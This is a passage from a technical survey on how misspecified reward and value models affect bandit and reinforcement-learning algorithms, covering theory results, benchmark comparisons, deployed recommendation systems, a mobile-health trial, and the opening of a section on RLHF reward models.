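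The test becomes harder to pass as the number of actions grows, because each new action adds checks and failing any one of them fails the test. There are up to 15,504 sets to check with 20 actions and five features, and about 3 × 10⁴¹ with 1,000 actions and 20 features.

### Noisy rewards

When rewards are noisy, the averages a learner sees are slightly off and could fall outside the region even if the true rewards are inside it. Banerjee and Gopalan therefore require that every action's reward could move by some amount δ without leaving the region. For the rewards 20 and 18, δ is 1, because moving each by 1 toward the other would make them equal. For 20 and 3, δ is 3, because the second reward has to stay positive.

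Their first theorem is that ε-greedy with an exploration rate of 1/√t in round t has regret of order Δ_max√T, where Δ_max is the largest gap of any action. Most of this regret comes from the random choices. Over a million rounds the learner makes about 2,000 random choices, and with two actions about half are wrong. This adds about 17,000 to the regret when the rewards are 20 and 3, but only about 2,000 when they are 20 and 18, although the model fits the second pair much worse.

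The bound does not include the time the learner takes to reach the region. With 20 actions and δ = 0.05, the learner needs around 400 observations of each action to estimate the rewards closely enough, and collecting these through random choices alone would take about 16 million rounds.

For LinUCB they prove regret of order d√T, up to logarithms. The usual proof breaks without a true coefficient vector θ⋆, because it needs θ⋆ to lie in the confidence set. Banerjee and Gopalan replace θ⋆ with a moving target θₜ, the least-squares fit that the learner's current mix of actions would give if there were no noise. The difference between θₜ and the learner's actual estimate is pure noise, so the confidence set contains θₜ with high probability. If x⋆ is the best action and xₜ the chosen one, the optimistic choice then gives

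x⋆·θₜ − xₜ·θₜ ≤ 2√β × (width of xₜ),

where √β is the radius of the confidence set.

In the robust region, θₜ always ranks x⋆ first by at least some margin m, so every wrong choice makes the left side at least m. Since the right sides sum to about d√T, the learner makes at most about d√T/m wrong choices, and each adds at most Δ_max to the regret.

The bound is thus proportional to Δ_max/m. This ratio is 17/6, or about 2.8, for rewards of 20 and 3, and 2/13.3, or about 0.15, for rewards of 20 and 18. The bound is again lower for the problem with the larger error.

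Banerjee and Gopalan also simulated ε-greedy on ten problems with three actions and two features, all drawn from the region of one action. The simulations confirm that regret follows the gaps and not the uniform error. A problem with an error of 9.02 had lower regret than one with an error of 0.23, because its largest gap was 12.07 rather than 50.69. Since they drew every problem from the region, the results don't show how often a real problem would be in it.

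### Contexts

In contextual bandits, the test uses the true rewards of all context-action pairs. A problem passes if every exact fit through d of these pairs ranks the best action first in every context. If it passes and every context has a positive probability of appearing, ε-greedy and LinUCB again have regret of order √T.

The news page with three age groups shows how strict this is. Article A's true click rates are 2%, 6% and 4%. Article B's rate is the same for everyone, so a line fits B's rates exactly. Three different lines each pass through two of A's three rates.

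| Ages that the line fits | Prediction at 20 | Prediction at 40 | Prediction at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 20 and 60 | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 40 and 60 | 8% | 6% | 4% |

If B's rate is 1%, all three lines correctly rank A above B at every age, so the page chooses correctly whatever mix of readers it has seen. If B's rate is 3%, 20-year-olds should see B, but the line through 40 and 60 predicts 8% for A at age 20. If B's rate is 7%, everyone should see B, but the line through 20 and 40 predicts 10% for A at age 60.

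Only rates for B below 2% or above 10% pass the test. In those cases one article is best for everyone, so the choice of article doesn't need to depend on age. But Banerjee and Gopalan also find robust problems in which the best action differs between contexts.

### Decisions in sequence

Banerjee and Gopalan extend the idea to fitted Q-iteration on episodes from a fixed policy. The algorithm fits values backwards from the last step. Their condition is that whenever the estimates for the next step rank the best action first in every state, the fit for the current step does too. Because the data come from one policy, the condition has to hold only for that policy's mix of data and small deviations from it.

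By induction, the greedy policy is then optimal at every step. The theorem assumes neither realizability nor Bellman completeness. In a problem with three states, two actions and two steps, about 1,300 episodes are enough to find the optimal policy with 95% probability, if the condition still holds when the frequency of each transition is off by 0.05.

The condition is harder to satisfy in reinforcement learning than in bandits because reinforcement learning adds estimated values to rewards. The paper's example uses a deliberately crude model class, in which the values of all state–action pairs at a step lie within a fixed distance of one common number. The closest member of this class keeps the true values in the same order but moves them closer together.

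In an invented example, the first action leads to state 2 or state 3, where the second action ends the episode. The rewards are 2 and 0 in state 2, and 10 and 4 in state 3. With a fixed distance of 0.75 and evenly collected data, the fitted value of the best action is 3.8 in state 2 and 4.6 in state 3. The best action has the higher fitted value in both states, but the fitted advantage of going to state 3 over state 2 is 0.8, while the true advantage is 8.

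If going to state 2 gives 0.5 more reward at the first step, the learner still correctly goes to state 3. If it gives 1 more, the learner goes to state 2 and loses 7. So only the order of the estimates matters at the last step, but their size also matters at earlier steps.

### Errors that shrink near the best action

A different way to define a harmless error is to compare it with the suboptimality gap of each action separately. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, introduced this idea as gap-adjusted misspecification, and Liu and colleagues developed it further in their 2025 paper. A model f satisfies the condition with parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, if every action x has

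|f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ ρ × (suboptimality gap of x),

where f₀ is the true reward function. With ρ = 0.2, the model may be off by 2 for an action that is 10 worse than the best, but only by 0.02 for one that is 0.1 worse.

Such a model identifies the best action and predicts its value exactly. The best action has a gap of zero, so the model's error there is zero. For any other action, the prediction can exceed the true value by at most ρ times the gap, so it stays below the best action's value by at least (1 − ρ) times the gap.

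The table applies the condition to the model with features 3 and 1.

| True rewards | Uniform error | Gap | Smallest possible ρ | In the robust region? | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 3 | 2.75 | 17 | 0.22 | yes | 0 |
| 20 and 18 | 8.5 | 2 | 5.7 | yes | 0 |
| 14 and 16 | 8.5 | 2 | 17 | no | 2 |
| 18 and 20 | 10.5 | 2 | 21 | no | 2 |

The rewards 20 and 18 are in the robust region, although they do not satisfy the gap-adjusted condition for any ρ below 1. The needle problem with an error of 0.1 is outside the robust region but satisfies the condition with ρ = 0.1, because the linear model predicts the best action's reward exactly and is off by at most 0.1 for actions whose gap is 1.

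Zero error at the best action is a strong requirement. Liu and colleagues also study a weaker version in which all the predictions may be off by the same constant, and LinUCB can learn that constant with one extra feature. The model's gaps must then lie between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ times the true gaps. A model that is linear in a drug's dose still can't satisfy this if the best dose is in the middle of the range, because a straight line is either flat or highest at one end.

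### The self-bounding argument

LinUCB's regret bound survives under this condition because the model's errors are large only in rounds where the learner is losing a lot anyway. Let r be the loss in one round and w the coefficients of the gap-adjusted model. The model's error for the chosen action is at most ρr, so

r ≤ (loss according to w) + ρr, which gives r ≤ (loss according to w)/(1 − ρ).

If w lies in the confidence set, then by the usual optimism argument, the loss according to w is at most 2√β times the width of the chosen action.

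It remains to show that w lies in the confidence set. The errors in past rewards push the estimate away from w, but the sum of their squares is at most ρ² times the sum of the squared past losses. The previous inequality bounds those losses in terms of the widths, and the squared widths add up to about d log T. Liu and colleagues combine these facts in an induction over rounds. The induction works if ρ is small enough that the past errors account for at most half of the squared radius. LinUCB's regret is then of order d√T/(1 − ρ), up to logarithms.

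The permitted ρ for LinUCB is of order 1/(d√(log T)). Liu and colleagues obtain a better limit of 1/(16√d), which doesn't depend on T, for phased elimination with a wider threshold. As the algorithm drops actions, the gaps of the remaining ones shrink, and under the gap-adjusted condition the model's errors shrink with them. The design magnifies these errors by about √d, but if ρ√d is small, they stay below the gaps that the next phase has to detect. Under a uniform error, the errors stay the same size while the gaps shrink.

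Phased elimination then has regret of order √(dT log(kT)) with k actions, or d log(kT)/Δ if every other action is at least Δ worse than the best. It also changes its plan only about log T times (roughly 20 in a million rounds), which suits a company that can't update its system after every visit.

The permitted errors are small. The table gives the limits on ρ for a million rounds when the features, the coefficients and the noise all have size 1.

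| Features | LinUCB | Phased elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.0037 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.006 |

With ten features, the model's error on an action that is 0.5 worse than the best can be at most 0.0018 under the limit for LinUCB and 0.01 under the limit for phased elimination. Liu and colleagues point out that 1/√(log T) is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, so the dependence on T hardly matters in practice. The factor of 1/(8d) in the limit for LinUCB matters much more. Meeting these limits is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the rewards 20 and 3 need a ρ of 0.22, far above the limits for one feature, and LinUCB still finds the better action.

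Liu, Yin and Wang conjectured that a new algorithm could handle any ρ below 1. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, disproved the conjecture by adapting the needle problem to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret once ρ exceeds 1/√d by a logarithmic factor.

### Corrupted rewards

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues also connect wrong models with tampered data. If a competitor pays for fake clicks on a news page, the page's records contain the true reward, noise and some corruption. A misspecified linear bandit gives the learner data of the same form, with the model's error for the chosen action in place of the corruption.

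Some algorithms for corrupted rewards have regret of at most

c₁√T + c₂C,

where C is the total corruption of the rewards that the learner received. Under the gap-adjusted condition, C is at most ρ times the regret. In outline, the regret R then satisfies R ≤ c₁√T + c₂ρR, and if c₂ρ is at most 1/2, R is at most 2c₁√T. This is the self-bounding argument again, but now it works for almost any corruption-robust algorithm, and the learner doesn't need to know ρ.

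This generality comes with a stricter limit on ρ. For linear bandits, c₂ is of order d, and Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues show that this can't be improved when C counts only the corruption of the chosen actions. The reduction therefore needs ρ to be at most of order 1/d, up to a logarithm. Their separate algorithm for linear bandits allows ρ up to order 1/√d, the same as phased elimination in the 2025 paper.

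The reduction also gives the first guarantee of this kind for MDPs, covering those whose transition probabilities are approximately linear in d features. For every policy, the expected total model error along its path must be at most ρ times the reward the policy loses, where ρ is of order 1/(dH) and H is the number of steps. The model can be completely wrong about situations that only bad policies reach. But with ten features and 20 steps, if a policy loses 1 in total reward, the expected total error along its path can be only about 0.005, ignoring constants and logarithms.

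### A small uniform error and a fixed gap

When every suboptimal action is at least Δ worse than the best, a learner loses either nothing or at least Δ in each round. A method that guarantees a loss below Δ must therefore choose the best action. With ten features, no noise and a uniform error of 0.01, the design-based method for bandits loses at most 0.11, so it finds the best action if Δ is 0.12.

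In *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) prove a version for noisy rewards and changing contexts. Their algorithm, DS-OFUL, is LinUCB except that it adds an observation to its regression only if the chosen action's width is above a threshold.

Large widths can't keep recurring, so the algorithm stores a limited number of observations however long it runs. This stops the model's errors from accumulating as they do in LinUCB. In rounds where the algorithm stores nothing, the width is so small that the loss must be below Δ, and therefore zero. With high probability, total regret is at most of order d²/Δ, regardless of the number of rounds.

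The uniform error has to be below Δ/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang and colleagues also adapt the needle problem to show that efficient learning is impossible in general above that level. DS-OFUL needs Δ to set its threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves a similar bound without Δ by sorting observations into levels by width.

The constants in the proof make the permitted error very small. With d = 10 features, rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of Δ = 0.1, the uniform error must be below about 0.00006. The true limit is probably much higher, so the result is more useful for showing how the permitted error scales with Δ and d than for the specific limit it gives.

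### The action gap

A minimum gap is hard to satisfy when there are many contexts, because a single reader who is nearly indifferent between two articles makes Δ tiny. But showing that reader the worse of the two loses almost no reward.

Farahmand used this observation in 2011 to explain why reinforcement learning often produces good policies while its value estimates are still poor. He defined the action gap as the difference in value between the two actions in a state. He showed that if the share of states with a gap below t is at most a constant times t^κ, the greedy policy's loss is of order ε^(1+κ) instead of ε.

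In a bandit with two actions, an estimate with uniform error ε can pick the wrong action only where the gap is at most 2ε, and there it loses at most 2ε. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and ε is 0.01, only 4% of contexts have a gap below 0.02. The average loss is then at most 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008, compared with the usual bound of 0.02. Halving ε would cut the new bound to a quarter.

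Like Singh and Yee's bound, and unlike the results on LinUCB, this one takes the estimate as given.

### Models that only need to predict values

If a decision depends on only some of a model's predictions, we can also train the model on those predictions alone. In 2020 Grimm, Barreto, Singh and Silver formalized this idea for models of an MDP's rewards and transitions. They call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and set of value functions, if both give the same targets when a learner calculates a state's value from its reward and the values one step later.

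Suppose an action leads to a state worth 4 or a state worth 6, with equal probability. A model in which the action always leads to a third state, worth 5, is wrong about every transition but gives the right expected value. A planner that uses these state values would make the same decisions with this model as with the true one.

The equivalence holds only for these values. If the state worth 6 becomes worth 10, the true expected value rises to 7, while the wrong model still gives 5. Grimm and colleagues show that as the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the truth, until only the true model is left. A small model can therefore be good enough for a narrow range of decisions but fail when the goal changes.

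This approach changes what the learner fits, whereas the robust observation region describes when ordinary least squares happens to work.

### Whether anyone can check the conditions

The main objection to all these results is that nobody can check their conditions without knowing the true rewards, and a learner with enough information to check them would not need the model. The test for the robust observation region takes the true reward of every action as input. The gap-adjusted condition needs the value of the best action, which the learner is trying to find.

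One reply is that realizability has the same problem and is a stronger assumption. It is the ρ = 0 case of the gap-adjusted condition, and every realizable problem with a single best action passes the test for the robust region. Engineers can also benefit from a condition without checking it, because LinUCB and ε-greedy run the same way whether or not it holds. Banerjee and Gopalan present their theory as an explanation of why standard algorithms work, not as a method for designing better features. That aim is reasonable, but explaining a particular success would still require evidence that the problem was in the robust region.

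Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest that the gap-adjusted condition may hold where engineers have focused on modelling near-optimal behaviour. That is a reason to expect smaller errors near the best action, but not the zero error that the condition requires at the best action itself. The robust region is less strict, since a problem with room δ stays inside it after any small change in the rewards.

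A learner can also check for signs that its model is failing. With the true rewards 18 and 20, the fitted model always ranks action 1 higher, but ε-greedy still plays action 2 at random about 1,000 times in a million rounds. Comparing the plain average of each action's rewards with the model's ranking would then show that action 2 is better. This check is quick with two actions or 20, but with a million it would take about as long as searching without a model.

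## Tests on real data, in games and in deployed systems

An engineer can run a bandit algorithm on real data and measure how well it does without checking any of these conditions. On such data, realizability is almost certainly false, by an unknown amount. Comparing algorithms fairly is still hard, because an ordinary log contains rewards only for the chosen actions. Most large comparisons therefore start from data that didn't come from bandit problems.

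### Turning a classification dataset into a bandit problem

A classification dataset is a list of examples, each with some features and a correct label. If the examples are images of letters, the researcher treats the features of each image as the context and the 26 letters as the actions. The learner picks a letter and finds out only whether it is right, not what the correct letter was. The researcher has all the labels, so she can work out what any other choice would have earned. She can also compare the learner with an ordinary classifier that sees every label.

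In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) tested contextual bandit algorithms on 525 classification datasets from subjects such as medicine, gene expression and text. They added five datasets in which an example can have several correct labels and three in which some wrong labels are penalized more than others. All their models were linear. On 324 of the 525 datasets, an ordinary classifier trained on every label was still wrong more than 20% of the time. These errors come from both noisy labels and the limits of a linear model, and the error rate alone doesn't show how many come from each.

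The conversion leaves out much of what makes real bandit problems difficult. The examples come from a fixed list in random order, so nothing changes over time, and actions don't affect which example comes next. Rewards arrive immediately. When the features predict the label well, the right action also has a much higher expected reward than the others, so errors in the model are less likely to change the choice. Of the 525 datasets, 404 have only two labels, so a wrong answer implies that the other one is right, although the algorithms don't use this fact.

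### How the algorithms ranked

RegCB did best overall. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (Foster, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) introduced this algorithm, which extends LinUCB to other model classes. RegCB keeps every function whose squared error on the data so far is close to the lowest, and the highest and lowest predictions of these functions give an interval for each action. One version picks the action whose interval has the highest upper end. Another picks at random among the actions that could still be the best. To find the upper end, RegCB adds an imaginary observation with a very high reward and increases its weight until the fit to the real data worsens by the permitted amount.

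RegCB's regret guarantees require realizability and further conditions, because Foster and colleagues construct classes of N + 1 functions on which it can make about N mistakes even when realizability holds. They tested RegCB on 18 datasets, using both linear models and regression trees, and compared it with ε-greedy, the agnostic algorithm from *Taming the Monster*, and a method that trains several models on random resamples of the data. With trees, RegCB beat ε-greedy and the agnostic algorithm overall but sometimes lost to resampling. The comparison favoured the other methods, since they scored each one using its best parameter setting at every point in the run but used a single setting per dataset for RegCB.

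RegCB's intervals also shrank on the datasets examined in "Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles", which presents this as a sign that its conditions are reasonable. The shrinking is weaker evidence than the rewards, because LinUCB's intervals shrink around bad predictions in the step-function problem.

Bietti and colleagues compared five main algorithms: RegCB, ε-greedy, a resampling method called bagging, a purely greedy learner, and Cover-NU, a simplified agnostic method that explores only among actions that at least one of its policies recommends. For each pair, they counted the datasets on which one algorithm was significantly better and subtracted those on which it was significantly worse. The table gives RegCB's net wins.

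| Costs of a right and a wrong answer | Parameters | Against greedy | Against Cover-NU | Against bagging | Against ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 0 | fixed, 330 datasets | 7 | 26 | 49 | 68 |
| 0 and 1 | fixed, 330 datasets | 64 | 45 | 100 | 120 |
| −1 and 0 | tuned, 530 datasets | 30 | −37 | 8 | 84 |
| 0 and 1 | tuned, 530 datasets | 124 | −11 | 65 | 125 |

RegCB performed best with fixed parameters, and greedy was a close second under one way of encoding the costs. When the researchers chose the best parameters separately for each dataset, Cover-NU came first, but it also had the most parameters to tune. The fixed-parameter results are closer to practice, since a website can't rerun the same visits under many different settings.

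Subtracting 1 from every cost leaves the best action unchanged, but it helped the greedy learner significantly on 136 datasets and hurt it on 42. Bietti and colleagues suggest that estimates are less noisy when the most common outcome has a cost of zero. Early in a run most answers are wrong, and the subtraction changes their cost from 1 to 0. Adding a constant can also change the result of Banerjee and Gopalan's test for harmless misspecification.

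It is also surprising that a learner with no deliberate exploration did so well. A likely reason is that the contexts vary, so the greedy choice varies too and most actions get tried. This can't be the whole explanation when the model is wrong, because in the step-function problem the learner sees contexts spread evenly between 0 and 1 and keeps using both actions, yet still ends up with a bad model.

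Agnostic methods have to explore enough for the hardest problems, so they explore more than they need to on easy ones. On the 13 large datasets where the ordinary classifier was wrong at most 10% of the time, the greedy learner did best. But on some datasets, greedy and RegCB both did much worse than Cover-NU. Bietti and colleagues write that this was "perhaps due to a failure of modeling assumptions", but they didn't test this explanation.

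The agnostic methods in this comparison also relied on reward models, because the software replaced the search for the best policy with one linear regression per action. The results are therefore better evidence about how much to explore than about whether to model rewards.

On the two search-ranking datasets, the differences were small. The average loss on Microsoft's data was 0.794 for RegCB, 0.798 for greedy and Cover-NU, and 0.807 for ε-greedy, compared with 0.789 for a classifier with full information. On Yahoo's data, RegCB had 0.592 and the classifier 0.588. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan found that an optimistic linear algorithm did worse on Yahoo ranking data than one that ignored the features. But their problem had 500 fixed arms, and the learner could try each one many times. In the bake-off, each search brought a new list of up to six documents, so a learner that ignored the features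 would have had little to learn from.

### Games in which random play ranks the actions correctly

If researchers can list every state of a game, they can compare a learner's decisions with the best ones. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, did this for 155 problems without randomness, with up to tens of millions of states. They took 67 from Atari games, 55 from a collection of generated video games and 33 from simple grid worlds, and shortened many of them to keep the lists of states manageable.

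They then calculated the value of each action for a player who makes every later move at random. These values are usually very poor estimates of Q⋆, the value under optimal play. But in 104 of the 155 problems, always picking the action with the highest of these values is optimal.

The table compares this property with whether PPO finds an optimal policy within five million steps. PPO is a popular algorithm that trains a neural network to play.

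| Is it optimal to be greedy on the random player's values? | PPO succeeds | PPO fails | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 | 77% |
| No | 15 | 36 | 29% |

Even when the values under random play rank the actions correctly, a learner may need many episodes to detect the ranking. In the binary tree with one rewarding path and 20 levels, the correct first turn is worth 1 under the best policy and 1/262,144 under random play, while the wrong turn is worth 0 under both. A learner would need hundreds of thousands of random episodes to detect the difference.

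Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a measure that includes the number of samples. Their simple algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random playouts, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward. Then it does the same for the next step. With A actions, the effective horizon is the smallest value of

k + log_A(m)

for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. If this value is H and the game has T steps, the algorithm needs T² · A^H steps in total.

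For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon H is at most 10.2. The formula gives about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ for the worst possible game of that length. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million. Among the 95 problems that PPO solved, bounds based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps it needed, while the best older bound had 0.69. Across all 155 problems, a simple threshold on the effective-horizon bound separated PPO's successes from its failures with 86% accuracy.

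This is good evidence that very wrong values often lead to the right actions in common test games. But it doesn't test a misspecified model class, because the values are exact for a bad policy, and a learner that has to approximate them makes further errors. The problems are also deterministic, so a fixed list of moves solves each one, and the learner never needs to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't capture generalization, which is the main reason to use a model class.

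### Low Bellman error and inaccurate values

In most problems nobody can list the states, so engineers usually use the Bellman error as a substitute for the true values. This is the difference between an estimated value and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. If it is zero for every state and action, the estimates are exact. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small Bellman error is a much weaker guarantee of accuracy.

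The Bellman error compares two value estimates, so their errors can cancel. If the discount factor is 0.99 and every estimate is 100 too high, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. If each estimate is instead off by 1 in a random direction, the average size of the Bellman error is also 1, though the values are a hundred times more accurate. The less accurate estimates can even be better for choosing actions, because an error of 100 everywhere leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, while random errors of 1 can change it.

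On a finite dataset, the Bellman error can also be zero when the value estimates are wrong. If the data contain a step from state A to state B but nothing about what follows B, the learner can assign A any value and make the error zero by adjusting its estimate for B.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested both points on five simulated robots. For each robot, they estimated the values of a trained policy from data that noisier versions of the policy had collected. They compared two methods. One minimised the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fits its estimates to targets that it holds fixed during each fit. The table shows the results for the noisiest data, with value errors given as fractions of the average true value.

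| Robot | Bellman error, direct method | Value error, direct method | Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

The method with the far lower Bellman error had the higher value error for every robot at every noise level. When the direct method used Humanoid data from the noisiest policy instead of the policy under study, its Bellman error fell from 1.11 to 0.07, but its value error rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

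The networks were flexible enough to reach a low Bellman error, so a small model class doesn't explain these results. Fujimoto and colleagues measured how accurate the values were for a given policy, but didn't test whether the inaccurate values would have led to worse actions. Box wanted investigators to check for misspecification by looking for faults in the residuals, but here the worse estimates had the smallest residuals.

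### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A program can also do well in ordinary play and still make large errors elsewhere. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. These opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to win consistently with it without a computer's help.

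Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained the program on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it over several rounds against new attackers, and changed the design of its neural network. Some of the defended programs resisted the old attacks, but all of them lost to newly trained opponents, most of which had found new versions of the same basic attack.

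### News pages and advertisements

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on a log of visits to Yahoo's front page. LinUCB never chose an article for a live reader in that study, although its result is often described as a success in deployment. The log was from May 2009, when the page had shown randomly chosen articles to some visitors. Li and colleagues replayed it one visit at a time. If the algorithm picked the article that the visitor had seen, they kept the visit and gave the algorithm the result. Otherwise they skipped it. With 20 articles in the pool, this keeps about one visit in 20.

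Replay gives an unbiased estimate of the reward the algorithm would have received if visitors are independent draws from a fixed population. It can't show whether better articles make readers return more often. The study also reports click rates for a "deployment bucket", in which the page would always show the article with the highest estimated click rate, but these are also replay estimates.

The results allow a rough test of how much the linear model contributed. In the deployment bucket, LinUCB got 1.795 times as many clicks as random choice, and ε-greedy without reader features got 1.596 times as many. A third algorithm, which had no linear model, put each reader in one of five groups and estimated every article's click rate separately for each group. It got 1.781 times as many clicks as random choice, and so achieved nearly all of LinUCB's advantage over ε-greedy using only the reader's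 group.

The linear model was more useful when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shares some coefficients between articles scored 1.482, while the algorithm with five groups scored 1.398 and ε-greedy scored 1.234. A wrong model that shares information between articles can thus outperform separate estimates based on too little data.

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which used contextual bandits to order stories on the MSN home page for tens of millions of users. The service used ε-greedy with a large ε of 33%. In a randomized comparison with the editors' ordering, clicks rose by more than 25% over two weeks in one part of the page and by 5.3% in another part with ten times the traffic. The length and number of visits didn't fall, so the new ordering doesn't seem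 to have driven readers away.

Two smaller companies also reported gains. Complex, a media site with about 35,000 events a day, got over 30% more clicks than it did with its editors' choices. TrackRevenue, which selects landing pages for advertisements, earned 18% more revenue than it did with a bandit algorithm that ignored context. The TrackRevenue result is the most informative about models because the two algorithms were otherwise similar, so the difference mostly measures the value of using context.

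Unlike the converted classification data, the data in these systems changed over time. A policy trained on one day of MSN data got 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on that day's data, and 46% as many the day after. Even a perfect model of one day's readers and articles would therefore be badly wrong two days later. The service updated its model every few minutes to keep up with these changes.

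Logging errors can also distort estimates of a policy's performance. In one simulated fault, editors overrode 10% of the choices, and the log recorded the editors' article with the probability of the original choice. The policy's estimated performance was three times its real performance. When the log accidentally included the chosen action among the features, the estimate was 8.7 times too high.

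### Why a lift isn't a measure of regret

All these field results are lifts, meaning percentage improvements over some baseline. They don't measure regret, which compares the algorithm with the best possible choices, because nobody knows those choices on a real website. In an invented example, if the editors' ordering gets a click rate of 4% and the algorithm gets 5%, the lift is 25%, but the regret can't be calculated without knowing the best possible click rate.

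| Best possible click rate | Lift over editors | Regret per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 25% | 0.1 points |
| 8% | 25% | 3 points |

In the bottom row, the model's errors could be losing three times as much as the algorithm has gained, and the lift would be the same. Lift also depends on the baseline, so the same algorithm would show a larger lift at a company with worse editors.

A steady lift shows that the algorithm is better than the alternative it replaced, which is usually what the company wants to know. It doesn't show that regret is sublinear, because a learner that settled on a mediocre policy in its first week could produce the same lift.

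### A trial whose designers expected the model to be wrong

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. Five times a day, its algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed the algorithm for a 90-day trial in people with mildly high blood pressure. Each person provides at most 450 decisions, and step counts are very noisy, so the designers chose a small linear model that could learn quickly. They listed a wrong reward model among the main problems the algorithm had to tolerate.

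How much someone walks without a suggestion depends on her job, the weather and many things the phone can't measure. But the decision whether to send a suggestion depends only on how much it would change her walking. The designers therefore used action-centering, which protects the estimate of this change from errors in the rest of the model.

Suppose the algorithm sends a suggestion with probability 0.3. The regression variable for the suggestion is then 0.7 when one is sent and −0.3 otherwise, so its average is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0 in every situation. If the model predicts 500 steps too many on rainy days, that error is the same with or without a suggestion, so it is uncorrelated with the variable and doesn't bias the estimated effect. The method works only if the algorithm keeps choosing at random, so HeartSteps keeps its probabilities away from 0 and 1. This also helps researchers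 who analyse the data later.

This removes the need for realizability in one part of the model but not in the other, where the effect of a suggestion still has to be linear in a few features. An earlier 42-day study with 37 people had shown that this effect fades over time. To allow for fatigue, Liao and colleagues added a "dosage" variable that shrinks by 5% at every decision time and then rises by 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the previous decision time. The algorithm requires a larger predicted benefit when a further suggestion seems likely to reduce later activity.

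After the trial, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) used data from 91 users to examine whether the algorithm had learned anything about individuals. In *Did we personalize?*, they write that a regret bound "is not verifiable in practice", and they list misspecified models among the reasons regret might be high.

Some users' records look like clear successes for personalization. For one user, the algorithm came to predict that suggestions would help when the person's activity at that time of day had been steady and do harm when it had been variable. But the algorithm makes random choices and learns from their results, so such a pattern can arise by chance. To check this, Ghosh and colleagues simulate users for whom this variability doesn't change the effect of suggestions, run the algorithm on them many times, and count how often the same pattern appears. If 12 of the 91 real users show it and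 a typical simulation produces about 11 (invented numbers), the pattern is no evidence of personalization. This method can rule out luck in the algorithm's choices as an explanation, but it doesn't measure how much a wrong model worsens decisions.

### Which deployments get published

Published deployments probably overrepresent successes, since a company whose bandit algorithm loses to its editors has little reason to write a paper about it. Agarwal and colleagues, who built the service they were evaluating, describe five applications. The three with live results all reported gains. Results for a technical-support system were too preliminary to report, and the figure for a cloud-computing system was an estimate from past data. Agarwal and colleagues also mention that failures they and others had met in earlier projects "are typically not published".

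This kind of selection can make a method look very good even if it makes no difference on average. Suppose the true lifts at 100 companies follow a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10%, and only companies with a lift above 10% publish. About 16 papers would appear, with an average lift of about 15%. The gain at MSN is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was measured in a large randomized test, but an engineer at another company can't tell from that test whether to expect the same gain.

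## Approximate reward models in the training of language models

Training a language model on its own answers is also a contextual bandit problem, in which the prompt is the context, every possible response is an action and the language model is the policy. Unlike clicks on a news page, the quality of an answer can't be counted, so developers replace the missing reward with a model of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people to compare answers, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model normally stays fixed while the language model trains, so the training never collects the data that would correct it.

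### From comparisons to a reward

An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual reward model assumes that each response has a score R, and that annotators prefer response a to response b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b)))).

Under the 1952 Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of their comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. Developers train a neural network to give scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

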